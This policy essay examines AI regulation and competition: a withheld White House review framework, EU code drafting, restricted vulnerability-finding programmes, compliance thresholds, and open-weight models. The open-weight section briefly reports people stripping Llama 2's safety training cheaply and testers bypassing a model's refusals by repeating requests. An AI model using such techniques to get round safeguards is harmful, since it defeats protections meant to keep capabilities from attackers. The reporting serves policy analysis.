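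The dispute is therefore about how much to withhold. The executive order draws a sensible line, since it classifies the benchmarking process but does not call for the framework itself to be classified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. A small developer needs to know how long a review takes, which office runs it and how to appeal, and an attacker would learn little from these details. Publishing the framework would only partly close the gap between the companies that officials brief and the rest, however, because the threshold would remain classified.

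Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the scheme to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison works for the framework's procedures but less well for test questions, which are more like the timing of a surprise inspection.

Protect Democracy first asked for the documents on 7 August, under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It argued that delay would make the documents useless because models were already passing through the review, companies and investors were making commitments under rules they could not see, and California's legislature was about to vote on its own AI standards. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received them from Protect Democracy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*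 (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

On 30 October the government refused to release the rest. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and it withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government's index does at least describe what it withheld:

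| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security, cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

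The national security exemption, one of these grounds, protects properly classified information, but in August an unnamed White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone. The government may have classified the text since then, or it may be relying on a part that was always classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November.

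The government offered the draft executive order in answer to Protect Democracy's question about its legal authority. In August, U.S. senators had asked the administration which legal powers it intended to use and which officials would decide on access to models. If the only answer is in a confidential draft, outsiders cannot challenge the scheme's legal basis any more easily than its contents.

The messages about trusted partners may be the most revealing evidence for the exclusion argument. The government said it withheld them because the partners were drawn from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. If the lists came from the AI labs, as the messages to the labs suggest, early access tends to go to organisations that already buy from the leading developers. A bank that is a large customer could start checking its systems with a new model weeks before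 a competitor that uses open-weight models. An independent security researcher might never appear on a list. The earliest messages predate the framework by five weeks, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

The exclusion could still be reversed. Officials have described the framework as a work in progress, and Congress could replace it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, told Nolan that the job belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". But the next major agreement also began with a small group, the heads of the leading AI companies, who signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It endorses regular meetings among them to set safety standards. Austin (2026) objected in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives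 and officials were making such choices without political accountability. Outsiders could read this accord, but only after its terms were settled.

### Europe published its drafts

The European Union drafted its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI much more openly, but critics still complained of privileged access. The code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The European Commission published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

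In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl objected that model providers had attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the code's drafting groups, while civil society had fewer chances to be heard. The Commission had announced the workshops at the start, reasoning that the code was addressed mainly to providers, and had promised to share minutes with the other participants.

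That answer justifies hearing from providers, but it does not remove their advantage. A drafter who spends an hour with a company's engineers will understand the company's difficulties better than those of a charity that submitted two pages of comments. Minutes let the charity see what the company asked for, which outsiders to the US process could not do. Unlike the US process, the workshops separated model providers from everyone else, so a smaller European developer could take part while a large organisation representing consumers or artists could not.

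The drafting favoured providers on some points and not on others. The third draft made it optional to assess a model for the risk of large-scale discrimination, a change that civil-society groups opposed. But the final code kept a requirement for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Google had criticised third-party testing during the drafting but signed the code anyway. Meta refused, complaining that the code went beyond the AI Act. Providers clearly had better access, and some changes suited them, but Meta would probably have signed a code it had helped to write in its own favour.

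Outsiders had months to find objectionable passages in the public drafts and campaign against them, which weakens the claim that outsiders cannot correct a rule in time. They still lacked equal time with the drafters, but that is easier to fix than a secret process. The Commission could have offered smaller developers and civil society workshops of the same length.

### Early access to a model that finds flaws

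Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, restricted access to a model rather than to the drafting of a rule. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public on safety grounds because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Through Glasswing, organisations chosen by Anthropic could use Mythos to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. They included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects.

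Choosing customers involves no regulator, so it is not regulatory capture. The objection is that the chosen companies got a head start. They could search their own products first, while a company outside the programme had to hope that somebody inside would find and report the flaws in the software it used. Anthropic would reply that a general release would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. That is a serious reason to limit the release of a model with these abilities, but it does not settle who should choose the recipients or how those left out can apply.

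In June a broader group announced Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* lists 19 participants, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also banks, telecoms companies, the Rust Foundation and small security firms such as Chainguard and Endor Labs. Participants contribute engineers or pay for them, which is a much lower hurdle than building a frontier model. A shared response team works with the volunteers and companies that maintain each project, so that maintainers do not receive dozens of separate reports about the same flaw. If nobody maintains an important package, Akrites commits to fixing it.

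Akrites also makes the clearest case for keeping a group small. Its founders argue that every additional party that knows about an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw before it is repaired. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20 parties, and about 87% with 200. A careless party is far more likely to leak than a careful one, but the risk does rise quickly as the group grows.

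The same arithmetic applies to the confidential exchange of jailbreaks among Frontier Model Forum members, and it is a fair answer to critics who want every developer admitted to such exchanges. But restricting admission puts those left out at a disadvantage. Once Akrites publishes a repair, attackers can use AI to work out what the flaw was and exploit it on any system whose owner has not installed the repair. The founders acknowledge this danger and want to judge the project by how many systems get repaired. Organisations that hear early can prepare, while a small company that learns of the flaw from the public announcement has to install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw.

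The case for confidentiality is strongest when it is temporary. Akrites can share what it knows about a flaw once users have repaired their systems, and after that nobody needs to belong to the group to benefit. The White House framework's confidentiality has no end date, and developers will need to know its procedures for as long as the government uses them. The risk of leaking an unrepaired flaw therefore cannot justify hiding how a company submits a model or who decides what happens to it.

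## Whether compliance costs keep smaller developers out

Exclusion from the drafting does the most commercial damage when the finished rule costs outsiders more than it costs the companies in the room. Smaller developers often expect safety rules to work this way. Their argument has four premises:

1. Safety duties are largely fixed costs, so a developer pays about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.
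2. Fixed costs weigh more on small firms.
3. The duties reach small firms.
4. The burden is heavy enough to keep firms out of the market or drive them from it.

Few people would dispute that fixed costs weigh more on small firms, and most safety duties are close to fixed. A written plan for managing catastrophic risk takes roughly as much work at a startup as at Google. Some costs grow with the business, since a company that releases more models has more to test, and one with more users will have more incidents to investigate. The serious disagreement is about which developers the duties cover and how much they cost.

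When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was still new, Glucina, managing director of Luminance, a company that makes AI for lawyers, criticized it in *Why big tech shouldn't dictate AI regulation*. Glucina welcomed the members' cooperation on safety research, but argued that uniform rules following big tech's lead would inevitably hurt competition, and suggested that this was the aim of initiatives like the FMF. The article offers no evidence of that aim. Glucina's complaint about costs also differs from the fixed-cost argument. Glucina argued that small companies try in good faith to comply with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while the giants can break the rules, win the market and pay the fines later. If that is the problem, the remedy is tougher enforcement against the giants, and lighter rules would do little to help.

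In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz called bad government policies the biggest threat to young technology companies.

### What $5 million a year would mean

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in staff, testing and outside audits. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first if every developer has to pay and then if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

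| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Just over $500 million | About 1% | About 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. An exemption removes that cost and gives the smallest company a slight advantage over every competitor above the exemption threshold. The company just above the threshold is then worst off, paying 1% of its revenue, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company pays, but that is unlikely to decide whether a business of its size survives.

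Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what an investor-funded startup can afford. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A startup that can pay for that can also pay for the $5 million duty, which would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million system and 0.25% to the cost of a $2 billion one. For Reflection AI, the duty would come to about 0.1% of the estimated $4.6 billion the company has raised.

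Time and people may be scarcer than money. Ten employees working full-time on compliance would be more than 4% of Reflection's estimated staff of 230. Delay could be worse, because a startup that spends $300 million a year loses $25 million for every month it has to wait to sell its model, five times the annual cost of the imagined duty. A law that requires developers to get permission before release is therefore a much more plausible entry barrier than one that requires them to publish a report.

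Large developers also have a cost advantage that predates these laws. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explained why the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training costs a great deal and serving another customer costs very little, so the average cost per customer falls as a company grows. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among developers behind the frontier. Compliance costs could do the most harm there, because $5 million might be a quarter of everything a small company has raised. The fixed-cost argument therefore depends mainly on whether the laws apply to such companies.

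### Whom the laws cover

The main frontier laws and proposals combine a compute threshold, which picks out the models, with various tests of the developer's size.

| Law | Status | Who has any duties | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost above $100 million | No separate tier |
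| California SB 53 | Enacted in September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
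| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, which means those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. A top tier starts above $5 billion and at $10 billion. |

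SB 1047 would have required safety plans and reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Its sponsors added the $100 million training-cost threshold by amendment, so that the bill would not come to cover ordinary developers as computing got cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom's objection in his veto message was close to the opposite of the startups' complaint. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

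SB 53, its successor, states an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), distinguishes large frontier developers from other frontier developers. A developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. An existing model card, the factual summary developers commonly publish with a model, is enough if it contains these items. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. None of this should take a company that has just trained a frontier model more than a few days.

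A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Developers can still partly control the cost of complying. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures, in which developers explain whether and how they manage the risks.

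New York amended its RAISE Act in startups' favour. As first signed in December 2025, the act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to JD Supra. It also covered certain smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A well-funded startup with no customers could have met the $100 million test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

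The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* burdens small developers less than its list of duties suggests, because its main civil penalties apply only to large developers. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that it also doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. A company that makes legal software using someone else's model, for example, therefore has no duties under the act.

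New York will also charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the new oversight office, but the clause does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the state divides the bill in proportion to revenue, the charge will not be a fixed cost. If it divides the bill equally, a company with $600 million in revenue will pay as much as Google.

Illinois's law is the only one of the three to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. If auditors are still scarce in 2028,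 a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold will have 90 days to hire one in competition with OpenAI and Google.

The EU AI Act has no revenue exemption. A startup whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, just as Google must. The startup can try to persuade the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, but making that case also takes lawyers and engineers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give more help to companies that adapt other developers' models, because an adapter generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

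### A federal bill that reaches further down

The FRONTIER Act is the leading congressional attempt to replace the state laws. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focuses only on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Even if that is true, the handful could include startups that the state laws exempt.

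A developer enters the lower tier of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) when it averages about $17 million a year in revenue and about $333 million a year in AI spending over three years. For a startup at those thresholds, the illustrative $5 million compliance cost would equal 30% of revenue but only 1.5% of AI spending. The startup would have to publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an annual audit. Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, it would have none of these duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

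The bill would also require more than SB 53 does of developers that fall in no tier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists risk assessments in the contents of every frontier developer's transparency report, whereas SB 53 requires summaries of them only from large developers. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, so a startup could not rely on California's more generous exemption.

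There is a reasonable case for this design. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for covering companies based on characteristics such as annual spending on AI research or computing, because spending indicates who is working at the frontier. A company with $1 billion to spend and almost no sales can build a dangerous model as easily as a profitable one, and it can afford an audit. The spending test would also stop covering a company as its costs fell. The bill reserves its most expensive duty, continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier, for the top tier.

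For now, the bill imposes no costs. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Whether cheaper computing will undo the exemptions

Defenders of these laws reply that the thresholds already exempt startups. Critics of SB 1047 answered that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers far more than frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the most common criticism of the bill's compute threshold. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost $25 million in four years and about $3 million in ten, which many ordinary software companies could afford.

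*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, and that one of 10²⁶ would cover between 45 and 148. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. The number of developers covered would grow more slowly than the number of models, because one large company may release a dozen models.

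Cheaper computing adds much less to small developers' duties under the American laws than under the European one. In California, a small company that crosses 10²⁶ operations owes a short report and any incident reports, and heavier duties apply only at $500 million in revenue. In Europe, crossing 10²⁵ operations triggers the full set of systemic-risk duties. The Commission can change the European threshold, but startups must rely on it to do so in time.

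California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, though only the legislature can make them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation and would require a review at least every two years. The department would have no power to lower them, which protects startups well but may weaken the bill as a safety measure.

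A startup near a threshold also has to work out whether it is above or below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation used to generate synthetic training data, and whether repeated computation counts twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Two states could give different answers about the same model. Large companies have lawyers and engineers to settle such questions, but a startup might spend more on working out whether it must publish a report than on writing one.

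The more serious threat to the exemptions is that small developers' models may become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. If that happens, a size exemption will protect competition but reduce safety. Legislators might do better to cover the dangerous models and pay for small developers' testing.

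### Duties that arrive through contracts

A small company that is exempt from a law can still face its requirements in a customer's contract. A bank that buys AI from a large, audited developer may start to ask every supplier for the same risk framework and audit report. A large developer may also require companies that build on its model to keep records or report incidents, so that it can meet its own obligations. Insurers could ask for the same documents before covering a startup. These customers, developers and insurers would not have to exempt firms below $500 million.

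Airia predicts that the duties in the Illinois law will reach downstream companies through contracts and procurement. Airia sells AI governance and compliance software, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction. The duties do not begin until January 2027, so the prediction is still untested.

SOC 2 reports are a good precedent for how a voluntary standard can become a condition of doing business. In a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant assesses how a company protects its customers' data. No general law requires one, but many American businesses will not buy software from a startup that lacks it, so startups now treat it as part of the cost of selling to large companies. Startups also benefit, since one report can replace dozens of different security questionnaires. A common AI safety standard could likewise help small developers if the assessment were cheap, but it would shut them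 out if passing required a staff like a frontier lab's.

Voluntary standards can also acquire legal force. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and the FMF publishes documents describing such practices. Developers can take their practices from elsewhere, but FMF members can follow guidance they helped write. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law mostly makes an existing practice compulsory, while a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold may have to start from nothing. A former congressional staffer described this advantage to Wei and colleagues, and it would exist even if no FMF member had wanted it.

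A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly would go further by treating a developer's safety protocol as meeting the state's requirement if the protocol was substantially similar and the developer agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. An agreement with a federal agency could also suffice. These provisions save money for any company that has already made such commitments elsewhere. They are most useful to companies that operate in many places, which tend to be large.

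The cost of any such standard to small developers will depend on details such as whether its tests scale with the model's risk and whether a startup can rely on tests the original developer has already run.

### Estimates and the data-protection precedent

The best-known official estimate of AI compliance costs is for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, not frontier models. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that verification might add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value, a noticeable burden for a small supplier. But the estimate predates the act's duties on general-purpose models, and a frontier developer's costs will be much larger in dollars and probably much smaller as a share of its spending.

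Economists have better evidence on the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these vendors for EU users fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

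Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a more lasting effect on entry. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR led about a third of existing apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the regulation took effect.

These findings support the idea that a well-meant technology law can reduce entry and favour the largest companies. But the GDPR covers nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with only modest relief for small ones, whereas the American frontier laws exempt almost all developers from almost all requirements. An app may also cost only a few thousand dollars to make, so a small legal bill can exceed its expected profit, but the same bill would not change the decision to spend $500 million on a model.

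The vendor study is more relevant to contracts than to direct compliance costs. Websites chose which vendors to keep, and they trusted the large ones more or found them harder to do without. Banks and hospitals might likewise choose a famous AI developer over an unknown one, even if the law imposed no requirements on the customer or the startup. The two studies measure competition and entry, but not whether the gain in privacy was worth the loss of either. For a frontier safety law, the similar question is whether a lower risk of mass harm would be worth such a loss.

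### Who has entered and left the frontier

In the best-known cases, investors kept funding new frontier developers as AI laws arrived, which suggests that compliance costs were not already keeping companies out. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, raised about $2 billion within months, after the EU had adopted its AI Act. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025, less than two weeks after California enacted SB 53. However, neither company had anything like the revenue that would trigger the heavier American duties, so their fundraising is better evidence that the exemptions work than that the duties are inexpensive to meet.

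Europe is a harder test because its law has no revenue exemption. The French developer Mistral, which is far smaller than OpenAI or Google, signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 and stayed in business. But one company's survival does not show how much it spent on compliance, and Mistral may have gained from European customers who preferred a local supplier.

The number of frontier developers does not seem to have shrunk since the first proposals. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leaders. Two years later Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies building frontier systems, and noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had replicated the approach behind OpenAI's o1. The two papers defined frontier developers differently, so the figures do not prove that the field grew.

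The clearest case of a smaller developer leaving the frontier had little to do with regulation. Inflection, which signed the White House's voluntary commitments alongside the FMF's founders in 2023, largely stopped competing to build frontier models in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff. California's legislature had not yet passed SB 1047, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models would not take effect for more than a year. Inflection had raised over $1 billion, but its largest competitors could spend far more.

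This evidence has a large gap because lists of funding rounds omit founders who decided against starting a company. The laws are also very new, with SB 53 in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws not yet in effect. Economists often look for deterrence by checking whether firms cluster just below a threshold, as they do in some countries where extra employment rules apply above a certain number of workers. Few AI developers are near $500 million in revenue, so economists would learn little from such a test today. They could learn more by checking whether training runs stop just short of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, but only if developers disclosed how much computation they used.

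## Whether safety rules disadvantage open-weight models

Money can solve most of the problems that safety laws create for small developers, but it cannot help open-weight developers meet requirements that are impossible for them to carry out. Suppose a law requires every developer to watch for misuse, cut off dangerous users and shut its model down in an emergency. OpenAI could comply, because it controls access to its closed models. A developer that has published a model's weights does not see most of the requests, has no accounts to close and cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines. It could comply only by not publishing the weights. An exemption for small companies would not answer this complaint, because large open-weight developers such as Meta would be equally unable to comply.

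Some duties depend on hosting much more than others:

| Duty | Developer of a closed model | Developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Can comply | Can comply |
| Test the model before release | Can comply | Can comply, since it still holds the only copy |
| Report incidents | Can search its own records | Knows only what others tell it |
| Repair a weak safeguard | Can change the model for everyone | Can offer a new version, which users may ignore |
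| Monitor use and ban users | Can comply | Can do so only on a service it runs itself |
| Withdraw the model | Can comply | Cannot reach downloaded copies |

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how a legislature can create this problem and partly fix it. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which alarmed open-source advocates. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then amended it so that the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and a court might have considered whether publishing a dangerous model with removable safeguards met that standard.

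The state laws enacted since then mainly require developers to publish plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits, all of which an open-weight developer can do. The White House's review scheme exempts open models. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised the exemption because open models arguably pose the greatest risks. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed the scheme's coverage as unresolved. So far, though, American rules have mostly spared open-weight developers the duties they could not perform.

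### The quarrel of 2023 and where its parties stand now

The accusation that large labs wanted to regulate open models away became a public quarrel in late October 2023, days before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In a post reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He said scientists who sincerely feared disaster were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. In Yandle's terms, he was describing the executives as bootleggers and the scientists as Baptists.

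Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made a similar charge. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported his view that big technology companies were exaggerating the risk of extinction. Ng thought they would rather not compete with open source, and that their lobbyists could use that fear against it.

Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. In the interview reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he said he worried about harms such as misinformation and bias, about bad actors repurposing the technology, and about keeping future systems under control. Only the worry about bad actors bears directly on open weights, because he described it as a question of who gets access. He wanted governments to start working on the problem well before the danger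 arrived.

Hassabis's denial did not settle the matter, because he would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. Nor did LeCun's post, which gave no evidence of what the three executives had asked any government to do. Both men also worked for companies with a stake in the answer. Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, while DeepMind's parent company was selling access to closed ones.

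On 31 October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness, which LeCun and Ng signed. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary technology. They argued that independent researchers find more faults when they can examine a model themselves, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Mozilla still holds this position and signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights.

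Five weeks later, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance to promote open development. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) described technology companies that all said they wanted regulation but were lobbying for different versions of it. The AI Alliance now has more than 200 members. Its main project, Tapestry, is meant to let institutions around the world train a shared open model without handing over their data. Each participant would train on its own computers and exchange only the resulting parameters. If this works at the frontier, it will reduce the cost of entry in a way that no change to safety law could. But representatives of major contributors will govern the project, so large organisations may set the terms for smaller participants there too.

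LeCun has since left Meta. He now chairs the startup AMI Labs and advises the alliance on science, and his opinion has not softened. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight, he accused the company of using questionable studies to get open models regulated, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to "medieval obscurantism". But he also said that language models can invent new things in coding and mathematics. Coding skill is much of what an attacker needs to find and exploit software flaws, so this concession weakens his case on cyberattacks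 more than on biology.

Ng also continues to suspect the labs' motives. In June 2026 he objected to Anthropic's restriction on using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing language models, and said the company was using safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. He thought Anthropic's limits on hacking and biological weapons were well justified. Google signed the open-weights letter shortly before Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, in August. The signature suggests that Google, at least, does not want a ban.

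### What a developer loses on release

Whatever the motives of its supporters, the safety case for treating open models differently is that users can remove the models' safeguards. Developers train a model on examples of refusing harmful requests, which adjusts its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Many closed models also have separate filters that screen requests and answers, but a person who runs a downloaded model can leave such filters out.

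The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, met little resistance when it tried open models on hacking tasks in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a program functioned from its compiled code, and that the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. People also trick closed models, but the developer can notice and respond.

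The second loss is permanent because nobody can recall the weights if researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after release. Governments face much the same problem. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

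None of this is a reason to restrict a model without dangerous abilities. Amodei calls such open models a public good in the statement Anthropic published in July 2026. Openness also has safety benefits. AISI's researchers use access to weights for some of their work on understanding models, and organisations with sensitive data can run an open model without sending anything to its developer. The safety argument therefore applies to a small number of very capable models, and its strength depends on how capable open models have become.

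### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The institute measured the gap by matching each open model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test. The first was 70 separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography, with five attempts at each. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

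| Open-weight model | Separate tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although each would be less likely to get far.

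AISI tested only two open models for the 2026 estimate, and it regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. The networks also had no active defenders. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly. The estimate covers hacking and cannot be applied to biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* separately used outside data on general performance to put open models four to eight months behind.

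It is also uncertain whether the gap will keep shrinking. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI did not claim that open models would soon match them, and later tests suggest that they had not yet. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a powerful open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

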